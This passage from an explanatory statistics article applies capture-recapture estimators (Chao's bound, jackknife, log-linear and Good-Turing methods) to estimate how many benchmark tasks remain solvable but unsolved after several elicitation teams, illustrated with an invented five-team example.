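- E(f0) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ
- E(f1) = t × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹
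- E(f2) = [t(t − 1)/2] × Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers aᵢ and bᵢ:

(Σ aᵢbᵢ)² ≤ (Σ aᵢ²) × (Σ bᵢ²)

Now let aᵢ be the square root of (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ, and let bᵢ be pᵢ times the square root of (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻². Then aᵢ² is the term in the sum for f0, bᵢ² is the term in the sum for f2, and aᵢbᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹, the term in the sum for f1. Putting the three expected counts into the inequality gives

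[E(f1)/t]² ≤ E(f0) × 2E(f2) / [t(t − 1)]

and solving for E(f0) gives

E(f0) ≥ [(t − 1)/t] × E(f1)² / [2E(f2)]

The evaluator doesn't know the expected counts, so the last step is to use the observed ones instead. This gives the classical Chao estimator:

N = S + [(t − 1)/t] × f1² / (2 × f2)

For the invented example that is 56 + 0.8 × 169/10, or 69.5.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if all the solve probabilities are equal. The unrounded expected counts in the example show this. For the 40 hard tasks alone, f1 is 13.1 and f2 is 2.9, and the bound is 23.6, exactly the expected number of hidden tasks. Adding the easy tasks raises f2 to 5.0 but hardly changes f1 or the number of hidden tasks, so the bound falls to 14.4.

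Chao and Colwell show that the estimate is good if the hidden tasks and the tasks with one solver have the same average solve probability, which is a looser condition than equal probabilities for all tasks. The solve probabilities of easy tasks can vary by any amount, provided that nearly all of those tasks end up with three or more solvers.

The guarantee applies to expected counts, so a real table can overshoot. If f2 had come out at 2 instead of 5, with the same union and f1, the classical estimate would have been 89.8. A bias-corrected form is less sensitive to small values of f2:

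N = S + [(t − 1)/t] × f1(f1 − 1) / [2(f2 + 1)]

With f2 at 5 it gives 66.4, and with f2 at 2 it gives 76.8.

Sources give slightly different versions of the classical formula. Chao's first paper on the estimator, in 1984, was about counts of individuals rather than repeated trapping. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* restates that version, in which the estimated number of unseen species is f1² / (2 × f2). Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, uses the same expression for repeated trapping, assuming many occasions and low capture probabilities. The factor (t − 1)/t came later. It barely changes the estimate with 50 trapping nights, but with five teams it reduces the estimated number of hidden tasks by a fifth. Without it, the example's estimate would be 72.9.

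Software can compute the estimate with or without the factor. *Extrapolated Species Richness in a Species Pool*, a help page for the widely used ecology package vegan, describes the factor as an optional correction that older papers did not use. Vegan applies it by default. Anyone who reports a Chao estimate for a handful of teams should state whether it includes the factor. Ecologists usually call the Chao estimator for tables like these Chao2.

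### An interval for the Chao estimate

For an interval, write A for (t − 1)/t and r for f1/f2. Chao and Colwell estimate the variance of the classical estimate as

f2 × (A²r⁴/4 + A²r³ + Ar²/2)

In the example, A is 0.8 and r is 2.6, so the variance is 106.3 and the standard error is 10.3. The textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 49.3 to 89.7. The lower end is impossible, because the teams have already solved 56 tasks.

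The solution, which Chao credits to Kenneth Burnham, is to treat the logarithm of the number of hidden tasks as normally distributed. Let h be the estimated number of hidden tasks, here 13.52, and let

R = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance/h²))

The interval then runs from S + h/R to S + h × R, so its lower end can never be below the number of tasks that at least one team solved. In the example, R is 3.77, which gives a lower end of 56 + 13.52/3.77 = 59.6 and an upper end of 56 + 13.52 × 3.77 = 107.0.

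The upper end of the interval exceeds 100, the number of tasks on the list, because the formula doesn't use the list's length. The evaluator can cut the interval off at 100. That leaves a range from 4 hidden tasks to all 44 of the unsolved ones, which fairly reflects how little can be established from five teams and 18 rarely solved tasks.

The interval contains the true total of 80, but partly because it is so wide. It accounts for chance variation in f1 and f2, but it is still centred roughly on an estimate that is too low.

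Several statisticians have tried to raise the bound by using more of the counts. One version that Chao and Colwell describe adds a term based on f3 and f4. In the example, this term adds 0.7 of a task to the bound.

### The jackknife

The jackknife is instead based on how much the union would shrink if one team had not taken part. Leaving out a team removes the tasks that only that team solved. The average loss across teams is f1/t tasks, or 13/5 = 2.6 in the example.

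Now assume that the shortfall of the union is proportional to one over the number of teams. With t teams the union is N − c/t for some unknown c, and with t − 1 teams it is N − c/(t − 1). Subtracting one from the other and solving for N gives the first-order jackknife:

N = S + [(t − 1)/t] × f1

Each team solved an average of 2.6 tasks that no other team solved, so with five teams the formula adds 4 × 2.6 = 10.4, for a total of 66.4. That total matches the bias-corrected Chao estimate by coincidence.

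The shortfall is unlikely to follow that simple rule exactly. The second-order version adds a term in 1/t² to the assumed shortfall and works out what happens when pairs of teams drop out:

N = S + f1 × (2t − 3)/t − f2 × (t − 2)² / [t(t − 1)]

In the example that is 56 + 18.2 − 2.25, or 72.0.

Burnham and Scott Overton introduced this approach to animal counts in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978). Like Chao's estimator it belongs to model Mh, and it makes no assumption about how the capture probabilities are distributed. Otis and colleagues give formulas up to the fifth order. For exactly five teams, the next two are:

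- Third order: S + 1.8 × f1 − 0.95 × f2 + 0.133 × f3
- Fourth order: S + 2 × f1 − 1.25 × f2 + 0.25 × f3 − 0.008 × f4

They give 75.9 and 77.9 for the example, and the fifth order is the same as the fourth when there are five teams.

Higher orders remove more bias but depend more heavily on f1, so they are noisier. The standard error rises from 4.3 at the first order to 6.5 at the second and 9.1 at the fourth. *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals* (Burnham and Overton, 1979) proposes selecting one estimator from the sequence by testing whether each order differs significantly from the one before, and stopping when it doesn't.

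In the example, the test statistic has to exceed 3.84 to justify moving up an order. It is 5.9, 4.6 and then 3.9, so the procedure barely reaches the fourth order, which gives an estimate of 77.9. That's very close to 80, but it shouldn't inspire much confidence, because with one task fewer in f1 the procedure would have stopped at the third order, with an estimate of 73.1.

Jackknife intervals are also somewhat unreliable. The first-order interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 57.9 to 74.9 and misses the true total, while the second-order interval runs from 59.2 to 84.7 and includes it. Otis and colleagues warn that for most populations these intervals contain the true number much less often than the stated 95%.

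### The results side by side

| Estimator | Calculation | Solvable tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 or Mt | Numerical search | 56.4 | 0.4 |
| Bias-corrected Chao | 56 + 0.8 × 13 × 12 / (2 × 6) | 66.4 | 10.4 |
| First-order jackknife | 56 + 0.8 × 13 | 66.4 | 10.4 |
| Classical Chao | 56 + 0.8 × 13² / (2 × 5) | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Second-order jackknife | 56 + 1.4 × 13 − 0.45 × 5 | 72.0 | 16.0 |
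| Fourth-order jackknife | 56 + 2 × 13 − 1.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 − 0.008 × 16 | 77.9 | 21.9 |
| True number | | 80 | 24 |

Every estimate is too low, mainly because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Even so, any of the Mh estimators is far better than assuming that only the 56 solved tasks are solvable, which is roughly the result M0 and Mt give.

### When the formulas fail

Chao's classical formula divides by zero if no task has exactly two solvers (f2 = 0), so the R package vegan uses the bias-corrected form in that case. If f2 were 0 in the example and nothing else changed, this form would estimate that 62 solvable tasks remain unsolved, although the list has only 44 unsolved tasks. An estimate larger than the number of unsolved tasks means the table has too little overlap among the rarely solved tasks to support any estimate. M0 and Mt give no finite estimate when no task has more than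 one solver, because the likelihood keeps rising as N goes to infinity.

If f1 is 0, Chao's estimator and the first-order jackknife both give an estimate of zero hidden tasks. That estimate is reasonable only if the list has no separate group of extremely hard but solvable tasks.

With only two teams, it's impossible to allow for unequal tasks, because two teams give just three counts, and those can't separate differences between tasks from other effects. The classical Chao estimator still produces a number, but it simplifies to (n1 + n2)² / (4m), the formula for two equal teams and equal tasks. Otis and colleagues suggest five or more trapping occasions for their methods, and Chao also recommends at least five.

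Very unequal teams can push the Mh estimators too high. For the strong and weak teams from earlier, which solved 90 and 10 tasks with 9 in common, the Chao estimate is 278 when the true number is 100. If the teams are random draws from one pool, the lower bound still holds for counts averaged over all the teams that might have been drawn, but that is little help to an evaluator with one lopsided table. An estimator for Mth would be more appropriate if one team solved several times as many tasks as the others, so it helps to compare the teams' solve counts before using an Mh estimator.

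### Which estimator to prefer

For two teams, Chapman's formula is the sensible choice, and its estimate is most reliable when both teams solved nearly every task. For three or more teams, the models M0 and Mt are mainly useful as a baseline, because they assume that a given team is equally likely to solve any task.

The two remaining options, Chao's estimator and the jackknife, respond very differently to a table full of rarely solved tasks. With five teams, even the highest-order jackknife adds only about twice f1, however few tasks have two solvers. Chao's estimator has no such limit. It exceeds the first-order jackknife whenever f1 is more than twice f2, and it grows quickly as the ratio of f1 to f2 rises.

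Chao tested both estimators in simulations of 400 animals with an average capture probability of 0.05. With five occasions, the jackknife averaged about 229 in each of four populations, and none of its intervals contained 400. Chao's estimator averaged between 398 and 438, and its logarithmic intervals contained the true number 94% to 96% of the time. The jackknife's estimates were too low because, at that capture probability, the traps miss nearly four animals for every one they catch exactly once, and the jackknife can't add that many. With ten occasions, the two estimators gave similar averages.

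Chao's estimator is the better choice when each team solves only a small share of the solvable tasks and most of the solved tasks have one or two solvers. This might happen on a new, very hard benchmark.

In the invented example, however, the average solve probability over the solvable tasks is 0.45, and 38 of the 56 solved tasks have three or more solvers. Chao says the method doesn't work as an estimate when capture probabilities are fairly high on average, and is only a lower bound when the higher counts carry real information. Otis and colleagues recommend the jackknife when many animals are caught a relatively large number of times. For a table like this one, I expect an evaluator would do best to report the Chao estimate as a probable minimum and the second-order jackknife as a somewhat better guess.

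## How task difficulty and shared methods bias the estimate

Differences in task difficulty made every estimate for the invented example too low. Shared methods can also lower an estimate, while different specialities among the teams can raise it. For two teams, one formula describes all of these effects.

### The covariance formula

Suppose team A solves task i with probability aᵢ and team B solves it with probability bᵢ. Over all N solvable tasks, these probabilities average ā and b̄, so team A should solve N × ā tasks and team B should solve N × b̄.

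If neither team's result on a task affects the other's, both will solve task i with probability aᵢ × bᵢ. The average of that product over all the tasks is ā × b̄ + cov, where cov is the covariance of the two teams' solve probabilities. The covariance is positive if both teams tend to do well on the same tasks, and negative if A is strong where B is weak. The expected overlap is N × (ā × b̄ + cov), and the Lincoln-Petersen estimator then gives roughly

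(N × ā)(N × b̄) / [N × (ā × b̄ + cov)] = N / [1 + cov/(ā × b̄)]

This is only approximate because it ignores chance variation in the overlap.

If the teams are equally good and only task difficulty varies, the covariance is the variance of the solve probability. The formula becomes N / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the solve probability divided by its mean. The same formula applies if one team's probability is a fixed multiple of the other's on every task, because the multiple cancels.

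In the invented example, the 80 solvable tasks have a mean solve probability of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so CV² is 0.605. The expected estimate is therefore 80/1.605, or 49.8, which matches the two-team estimate calculated earlier.

Moderate differences in difficulty do little harm. If the 40 easy tasks keep their solve probability of 0.8, the estimate depends on the other 40 like this:

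| Solve probability of the 40 harder tasks | CV² | Estimate (true total 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 78.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.111 | 72.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.360 | 58.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 49.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.951 | 41.0 |

If the teams are equally good, differences in difficulty can't push the expected estimate below the number of tasks that one team solves on average. For example, if each team solves 90% of the solvable tasks, the estimate will be at most about 10% too low. The bias can be largest when each team solves only a small share of the solvable tasks. In ecology, *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) describes this bias as a common reason that surveys underestimate the number of animals.

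Teams that specialise in different tasks have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose the 80 tasks are 40 hacking puzzles and 40 mathematics problems. Team A solves each hacking puzzle with probability 0.8 and each mathematics problem with probability 0.1, and team B does the reverse. Each team still solves 36 tasks on average, but the expected overlap is only 6.4, so the estimate is 36²/6.4, or about 202. A tool that only one team has can cause a milder version of this bias, as web search did on FrontierMath.

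Real teams probably have some of both, and the two biases can cancel out.

### Different task lists, same table

If evaluators knew the CV, they could correct for it, but they can't get it from a two-team table. Compare the invented example with a list on which 50 solvable tasks all have a solve probability of 0.72:

| Expected number of tasks | 50 tasks at 0.72 | 40 tasks at 0.8 and 40 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
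| Solved by each team | 36 | 36 |
| Solved by both | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Solved by at least one | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Hidden | 3.9 | 34.0 |

The two teams would produce nearly the same table from either list, but the first list has about 4 solvable tasks that neither team solved and the second has 34. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is about 50 solvable tasks for both lists, which is right for the first and 30 too low for the second.

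Results from five teams could distinguish these two lists, because the first should have only about one task with exactly one solver, while the second should have 13. But *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that, for any number of teams, there are other lists that have different numbers of unsolved tasks but can't be distinguished by their overlap.

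The proof is short. With t teams, the expected number of tasks with exactly k solvers is

E(fₖ) = C(t,k) × Σ pᵢᵏ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ

Multiplying out the bracket leaves only powers of pᵢ from k to t. So the expected values of f1 to ft depend on the tasks only through the t sums Σpᵢ, Σpᵢ², ..., Σpᵢᵗ. The number of tasks is Σpᵢ⁰, which is not one of these sums. Two lists with the same t sums therefore have the same expected counts, even if one has far more solvable tasks. With two teams, only Σpᵢ and Σpᵢ² matter, and the two lists in the table have the same Σpᵢ (36) and almost the same Σpᵢ² (about 26).

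Link's reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) compares two animal populations in an example that also applies to four teams. In one population, three quarters of the animals have a capture probability of 1/4 and the rest have 3/4. In the other, the probabilities follow a smooth beta distribution, with many close to zero. The expected values of f1, f2, f3 and f4 are in the proportions 28 : 18 : 12 : 7 for both populations.

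Suppose four teams solved 65 of 150 tasks with exactly those counts. The two-group population implies 20 hidden tasks, and the beta curve implies 63. The Chao estimate is 16. The second-order jackknife gives 29, which is too high for the two-group population and less than half the correct number for the beta curve.

The total can't be determined without some extra condition, as Huggins (2001) concluded in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*. One possible condition is that no task is almost impossible. Huggins considered a condition of this kind, but Link (2004) showed in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* that it isn't enough. In one pair of populations, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point in six occasions. The predicted data are exactly the same for both, but for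 every 100 animals caught, one population has 15 uncaught and the other has 22. For another pair, the predictions match for any number of occasions up to nine.

*On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) gives conditions under which the expected counts fit only one distribution of nonzero probabilities. The invented example meets these conditions because it has five teams and only two levels of difficulty. An evaluator who knew the exact expected counts could therefore calculate that the example has 23.6 hidden tasks.

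Evaluators don't know the exact expected counts, though. Suppose 10 of the 20 impossible tasks in the example instead had a solve probability of 0.01. That would add 9.5 hidden tasks but only 0.5 to f1, which is too small a change for an evaluator to notice.

### Settling for a minimum

One response is to estimate a lower bound instead of the total, as Chao did. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, explain that an upper bound is much harder because there may always be a large number of extremely rare species, and adding them barely changes the expected data. They prove that a method can't guarantee 95% confidence in its upper limit for every possible population unless that limit is often infinite. An evaluator can at least cap the limit at the number of tasks on the list.

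Mao and Lindsay also derived a series of increasingly high lower bounds, the first of which is Chao's. They worked with Poisson counts, but the same algebra carries over to a solve table. Let rₖ be fₖ divided by C(t,k). Then the first two bounds on the number of hidden tasks are

- r₁² / r₂
- (r₁²r₄ − 2r₁r₂r₃ + r₂³) / (r₂r₄ − r₃²)

In the invented example, r₁ is 13/5 = 2.6, r₂ is 5/10 = 0.5, r₃ is 9/10 = 0.9 and r₄ is 16/5 = 3.2. The first bound, which is the classical Chao estimate, is 13.5 hidden tasks and the second is 24.6, compared with a true number of 24.

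The second bound comes much closer than Chao's here because it is exact, apart from sampling error, for a list with two levels of difficulty. But it is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If f2 were 4 instead of 5, with the other counts unchanged, the second bound would rise to 42.2, and if f2 were 6 it would fall to 17.2. Chao's bound would only move to 16.9 or 11.3. For a list with five teams and fewer than a hundred tasks, I would use Chao's bound and treat the second as a rough indication of how much higher the true number might be.

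Link wrote that without strong assumptions, the observed counts provide essentially no information about f0. Mao calls this over-pessimistic because a lower bound can still be useful. If a survey finds 20,000 injecting drug users in Los Angeles, the true number could be anywhere from 20,000 to the population of the city, and it would help health officials to know that it is at least 30,000. Both are partly right. A lower bound of 14 hidden tasks can persuade an evaluator to keep going, but a lower bound of zero doesn't show that the teams have found everything.

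Some software may present a lower bound as an estimate of the total. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that if the distribution of capture probabilities is left unspecified, a maximum likelihood estimate based on the full data converges to the highest lower bound that the data can support. An evaluator should read such an estimate as a minimum.

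Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest instead estimating only the number of animals whose capture probability is above some threshold, and report much less uncertainty as a result. For elicitation, this could mean counting only tasks that a team from the pool would solve at least 5% of the time. That is a sensible target for someone planning to recruit two or three more teams, but it's less suitable if the worry is that one of a thousand users will find a way to make the model do something dangerous.

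### Assuming a shape

If evaluators are willing to assume how solve probabilities vary across tasks, they can estimate the total itself. Three types of model are common:

- A beta-binomial model assumes that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters.
- A finite mixture, also called a latent class model, assumes that the tasks fall into a few groups, with equal probabilities within each group.
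- A Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each task an easiness aᵢ and each team a skill bⱼ. The log odds of a solve, ln[p/(1 − p)], are aᵢ + bⱼ. To estimate the total, statisticians usually also assume a shape for the distribution of the aᵢ, such as a normal curve.

The Rasch model has the advantage of letting both teams and tasks vary, so it is a version of the model Mth.

Holzmann and colleagues worked out how many trapping occasions the first two families need to determine the total. For a beta-binomial model, three are enough. A mixture of m groups needs 2m, so an evaluator with five teams can fit two groups of tasks but not three. These results hold only within each family. Four teams are enough to fit either a beta curve or a two-group mixture, the same two models that gave different estimates of 20 and 63 hidden tasks.

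Even if the family of distributions is right, a small table may not narrow the estimate much. In the invented example, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 0.8 implies 9 hidden tasks, and one with parameters 0.5 and 0.6 implies 21, yet the observed counts are only about 5% more probable under the first than under the second. Both fit moderately well at best because the tasks actually fall into two groups, which an evaluator wouldn't know.

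Coull and Agresti (1999), in *The Use of Mixed Logit Models to Reflect Heterogeneity in Capture-Recapture Studies*, compared several models on real data, including a study in which trappers caught 68 different snowshoe hares over six days. The Rasch model with normally distributed easiness gave a total of 92 hares (95% interval 75 to 154). A two-group mixture gave 77 (71 to 87), and a model that treated all hares alike gave 75. Nobody knew the true number, but Coull and Agresti distrusted the narrower intervals because such intervals missed the true value too often in their simulations.

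An assumed shape failed badly on a second dataset. After a hepatitis A outbreak at a college in Taiwan, three lists recorded 271 cases between them. A later blood test of all the students put the true number at about 545. The normal Rasch model estimated a total of 4,551, with an interval from 758 to infinity, which excludes 545. One more case on all three lists would have raised the estimate to 5,443, and one fewer would have lowered it to 3,856. The two-group mixture fitted every total from 479 upwards equally well, so it gave no single estimate.

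Mao, Yang and colleagues (2016) also obtained 479 as a lower bound from the same data in *Estimating population sizes with the Rasch model*, and it was by far the best estimate available. The lower bound was less accurate in their simulations with 500 individuals and normally distributed easiness, where its median was about 405 and the normal Rasch model's was close to 500. When they instead gave 95% of individuals a capture probability of 0.25 and made the other 5% certain to be caught, the lower bound was almost exactly right and the normal Rasch estimate was nearly five times too high.

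The jackknife doesn't name a distribution, but Link argues that it still makes an assumption, which is implicit in its rule for how the union's shortfall shrinks. No finite mixture follows that rule, and the invented example is a finite mixture, so the jackknife's good result there was partly luck. I think this criticism is right. The jackknife can still be useful, but its results on earlier inspections are a better reason to use it than the theory is.

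### Using outside information

Link advises finding out why some individuals are harder to catch and using that in the estimate. If the evaluator in the invented example knew which tasks were easy and which were hard, they could remove the bias by estimating each group separately. On the easy tasks, the two teams solve 32 each and have 25.6 in common, which gives an estimate of 40. On the hard tasks, they solve 4 each and have 0.4 in common, which also gives 40. The sum is 80, the correct total, although in real data an overlap as small as 0.4 would be mostly noise.

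Software researchers have tried something similar. Briand and colleagues report that Vander Wiel and Votta improved the Mt estimates in a simulation by grouping defects into classes with more similar detection probabilities. Wohlin and colleagues grouped faults by how many inspectors had found them, and concluded that this could help. Their approach adds no outside information, so Link's objection still applies. It would be better to group tasks by features known before any team starts, such as how long a task takes a human.

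*drpop* (2021), which describes an R package for this approach, requires the lists to be independent among individuals with the same recorded features. Two tasks that take a human one hour may still differ greatly in difficulty for the model, and these remaining differences will bias the estimate. But an evaluator can check whether the features predict which tasks get solved, while no one can check the shape of an unseen distribution.

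### When teams share methods

So far we have assumed that the teams work independently on each task. If they don't, the covariance has a second part. *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data* (Chao, Tsay and colleagues) distinguishes dependence caused by differences between individuals from direct dependence between the lists. Both change the overlap, and a two-team table shows only their combined effect.

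To isolate the effect of direct dependence, suppose each team has a 0.45 chance of solving each of the 80 solvable tasks. On average, two independent teams solve 36 tasks each and have 16.2 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 80. Now suppose team B gets team A's solutions to 9 tasks and attempts the rest as before. B's expected number of solves rises to about 41 and the expected overlap to about 21, so the estimate falls to about 70.

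In the invented example, the same leak lowers the two-team estimate only from 49.8 to 48.6, because most of A's solutions are to easy tasks, which B would probably have solved anyway. Leaks distort the Chao estimate more if they involve tasks that only one team solved. If three of the 13 such tasks in the five-team table each leaked to one other team, f1 would fall to 10 and f2 would rise to 8. The estimated number of hidden tasks would drop from 13.5 to 5, although the teams together had solved no additional tasks.

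Shared scaffolds have a similar effect without any leak. If two teams use a scaffold that can't open PDF files, both will fail every task that needs one, so they will tend to succeed on the same tasks. When teams bring their own models, a shared base model can have the same effect. If every team elicits the same model, as in a proper solve table, the model's strengths and weaknesses are part of each task's difficulty.

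An evaluator can check for shared methods by comparing the overlap for every pair of teams, allowing for how many tasks each team solved. In the invented example, each pair should have about 26 tasks in common. If nine of the ten pairs were near that number and the tenth had 34, the evaluator should ask the teams in that pair what they shared. The check can't detect something that all five teams share, because this raises every pair's overlap, just as differences in difficulty do.

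Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins suggest another check in *Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*. They fit Mb, the model in which a first capture affects later ones, and its variants, and treat a good fit as a possible sign that inspectors communicated. They tried this on data from an experiment in which 27 students found 33 of 37 known faults. With the students in their published order, the estimate was 47. After they sorted both the students and the faults by number of finds, it was 33, with a standard error of 0.002 in two cases. I wouldn't rely on a check whose result depends so much on how the analyst sorts the data.

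If two teams shared most of their methods, the simplest remedy is to merge their columns and treat them as one team. Suppose again that all 80 tasks have a solve probability of 0.45, but teams A and B share a scaffold and have 28 solves in common instead of the 16.2 expected if they were independent. Lincoln-Petersen applied to A and B gives 46. Together they solve 44 tasks, and an independent team C solves 36, of which 19.8 are expected to be among those 44. Applying Lincoln-Petersen to the merged team and C gives 44 × 36 / 19.8 = 80, the correct total.

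### The three-team formula

With three teams, an evaluator can use a log-linear model to allow for dependence between every pair without knowing which teams shared which methods. Stephen Fienberg introduced these models to this field in 1972. Let n110 be the number of tasks that teams A and B solved and C did not, and so on for the other patterns. The unknown is n000, the number of hidden tasks.

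The model measures how strongly A's and B's results go together with an odds ratio, which is 1 if they are independent. Among the tasks that C solved, the odds ratio is

(n111 × n001) / (n101 × n011)

and among the solvable tasks that C failed, it is

(n110 × n000) / (n100 × n010)

The model assumes that these two are equal, which statisticians call having no three-way interaction. Setting them equal and solving for n000 gives

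n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)

When A and B share a scaffold and C is independent, this formula gives 19.8 hidden tasks, which is exactly right. It works in this case for any amount of sharing between A and B, because their odds ratio is the same whether or not C solved the task.

It does less well when the dependence comes from difficulty. With the invented difficulties and three teams, n111 is 20.52, each of the three patterns with two solvers has 5.48 tasks, and each pattern with one solver has 4.52. The estimate is

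20.52 × 4.52³ / 5.48³ = 11.5

but the expected number of hidden tasks is 29.5. The two odds ratios are not equal here. Among the tasks that C solved it is 3.1, and among those C failed it is 7.9, because C's result changes the mix of easy and hard tasks. Even so, 11.5 is better than the classical Chao estimate for the same three teams, which is 3.7. With such small counts it's also very noisy, with an approximate standard error of 13.

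Another weakness of the formula is that its estimate depends on how many trivial tasks are on the list. Adding 20 tasks that every team always solves would raise n111 to 40.52 and leave the other counts unchanged, which would raise the estimate from 11.5 to 22.7 hidden tasks. Adding 40 would raise it to 34.0, which is too high. Trivial tasks don't affect the actual number of hidden tasks, so the evaluator could get almost any answer by choosing how many to include. Chao's estimate would stay the same.

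Something like this may have happened with the hepatitis data. The formula gives

28 × 69 × 55 × 63 / (21 × 17 × 18) = 1,042

missing cases, for a total of 1,313, when about 274 were really missing. Mao and colleagues found that the data fit a mixture in which about 8% of the recorded cases were certain to appear on all three lists. A group like that would inflate n111 in the same way as trivial tasks. So the three-team formula doesn't provide a lower bound, and an evaluator can't assume that its errors are on the low side.

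The data can't show when this is happening. Three teams produce seven observable counts and the model has seven parameters, so it always fits perfectly. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) quotes Fienberg's remark about extending the model to unobserved individuals: "We have no way of checking this assumption." The formula also can't show whether two teams are strongly associated because they shared a scaffold or because both found the same tasks easy.

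With more teams, the estimate can allow for more complicated dependence between them, but the table of counts soon becomes too sparse. For any number of teams, the general formula estimates the number of hidden tasks by multiplying the counts for all patterns with an odd number of solvers and dividing by the counts for all observable patterns with an even number. Five teams have 31 observable patterns, and in the invented example a given pair of teams should be the only solvers of half a task on average, so some of the counts in the denominator will almost certainly be zero.

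Analysts usually deal with this by leaving out some of the interactions. When most individuals appear on only one list, Coull and Agresti recommend a model that assumes the same strength of association for every pair of lists, because it gave fairly reliable intervals in their simulations. On the hepatitis data, though, its estimate was also 1,313. Wesson et al. (2022) warn in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* that choosing the wrong log-linear model can lead to incorrect and even implausible totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that analysts shouldn't produce an estimate if they can't justify the assumption behind it.

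For elicitation, that justification would have to come from how the teams worked. If the tasks are of similar difficulty and two of the three teams are known to have shared a scaffold, the three-team formula is a reasonable choice. If the main problem is that some tasks are much harder than others, the Chao lower bound is safer.

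## Predicting what the next team will solve

An evaluator who has already paid five teams may care less about how many solvable tasks remain unsolved than about how many of them a sixth team would solve. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes these as the questions of how much one could discover and how much one will discover. The second is much easier to answer, because a task that almost no team can solve adds one to the total number of solvable tasks but almost nothing to the number the next team is likely to solve.

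Link's two populations from the previous section, which can't be distinguished using four teams' results, are a good example. Suppose again that the four teams solved 65 tasks.

| Further teams | New tasks expected, two groups | New tasks expected, beta curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 34.3 |
| Unlimited | 20.3 | 63.0 |

One population has three times as many hidden tasks as the other, but their forecasts for a fifth team are nearly the same. The forecasts diverge as the number of additional teams grows.

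### One more team

If task i has solve probability pᵢ, the chance that t teams all fail it and the next team solves it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ. The expected number of new tasks from one more team is therefore Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ. The expected number of tasks with exactly one solver, from the derivation of Chao's bound, is

E(f1) = t × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹

Dividing this by t gives almost the same sum, with one fewer factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. So we expect one more team to solve roughly f1/t new tasks. This is the Good-Turing estimator applied to team data.

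Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, work out the estimator's properties for tables like this one, in which each sample either has or lacks each of many features. Their main application is genetics, where the samples are people and the features are genetic variants. The estimator needs no assumption about how the features' probabilities are distributed, so it works well even when tasks differ in difficulty in ways that make estimates of the total number of solvable tasks unreliable.

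In the invented example, the estimate f1/t for the number of new tasks the next team will solve is 13/5, or 2.6, and the true expectation is 2.4. Estimates of the total from the same table ranged from 56 to 78, when the true number was 80.

The 2.6 is also the average number of tasks lost by leaving out one team, which the jackknife uses. Ecologists plot the size of the union against the number of samples, averaged over every possible order of the samples, and call this an accumulation curve. In the example, the first five teams are expected to add 36, 10.0, 4.5, 3.2 and 2.7 tasks, and a sixth would add 2.4. The Good-Turing estimator uses the last step of the curve to forecast the next one.

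Each new team tends to add fewer tasks than the one before, so the forecast is slightly too high on average. The expected excess is Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹, which is 0.3 tasks in the example. It would be much larger with two teams. About 20 tasks would have exactly one solver, so the forecast would be 10 new tasks, but a third team would add only about 4.5. Most of those 20 tasks are easy ones that one of the two teams happened to miss.

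Even when the forecast of the average is perfect, the number of hidden tasks the next team solves can vary a lot by chance. If 24 hidden tasks each have a solve probability of 0.1, the team will solve none of them about 8% of the time, and five or more about as often. Ayed and colleagues give a 95% interval that holds for any number of samples and any set of probabilities. For five teams and the counts in the example, it runs from 0 to about 22, which is too wide to be very useful.

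That interval also assumes that solving one task doesn't make a team more likely to solve another. Eriksson gives the extreme case of animals that all live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. If all the hidden tasks depended on the same trick, the next team might solve none or 24. The average forecast could still be right, but the interval would be far too narrow.

The forecast also assumes that the next team comes from the same pool as the others. Comparing how many tasks each team alone solved helps to check this. If one team accounts for nine of the 13 such tasks in the example and the other four teams for one each, another ordinary team will probably add about one task, and the average of 2.6 is a poor forecast for either kind of team.

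### The chance that the next solve is new

Good's original formula was for draws that produce one item at a time, such as the words in a text. Applied to a solve table, it estimates the share of the next team's solves that will be new by dividing f1 by the total number of solves, which gives 13/179, or 7.3%. The true figure is 6.6%, since the next team should solve 36 tasks, 2.4 of them new. Multiplying 7.3% by the average of about 36 solves per team gives 2.6 new tasks, the same as the other version of the formula.

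The other 92.7% is the estimated coverage, which weights each task by its solve probability, so easy tasks dominate it. The teams have found a smaller share of the solvable tasks, 56 of 80, or 70%.

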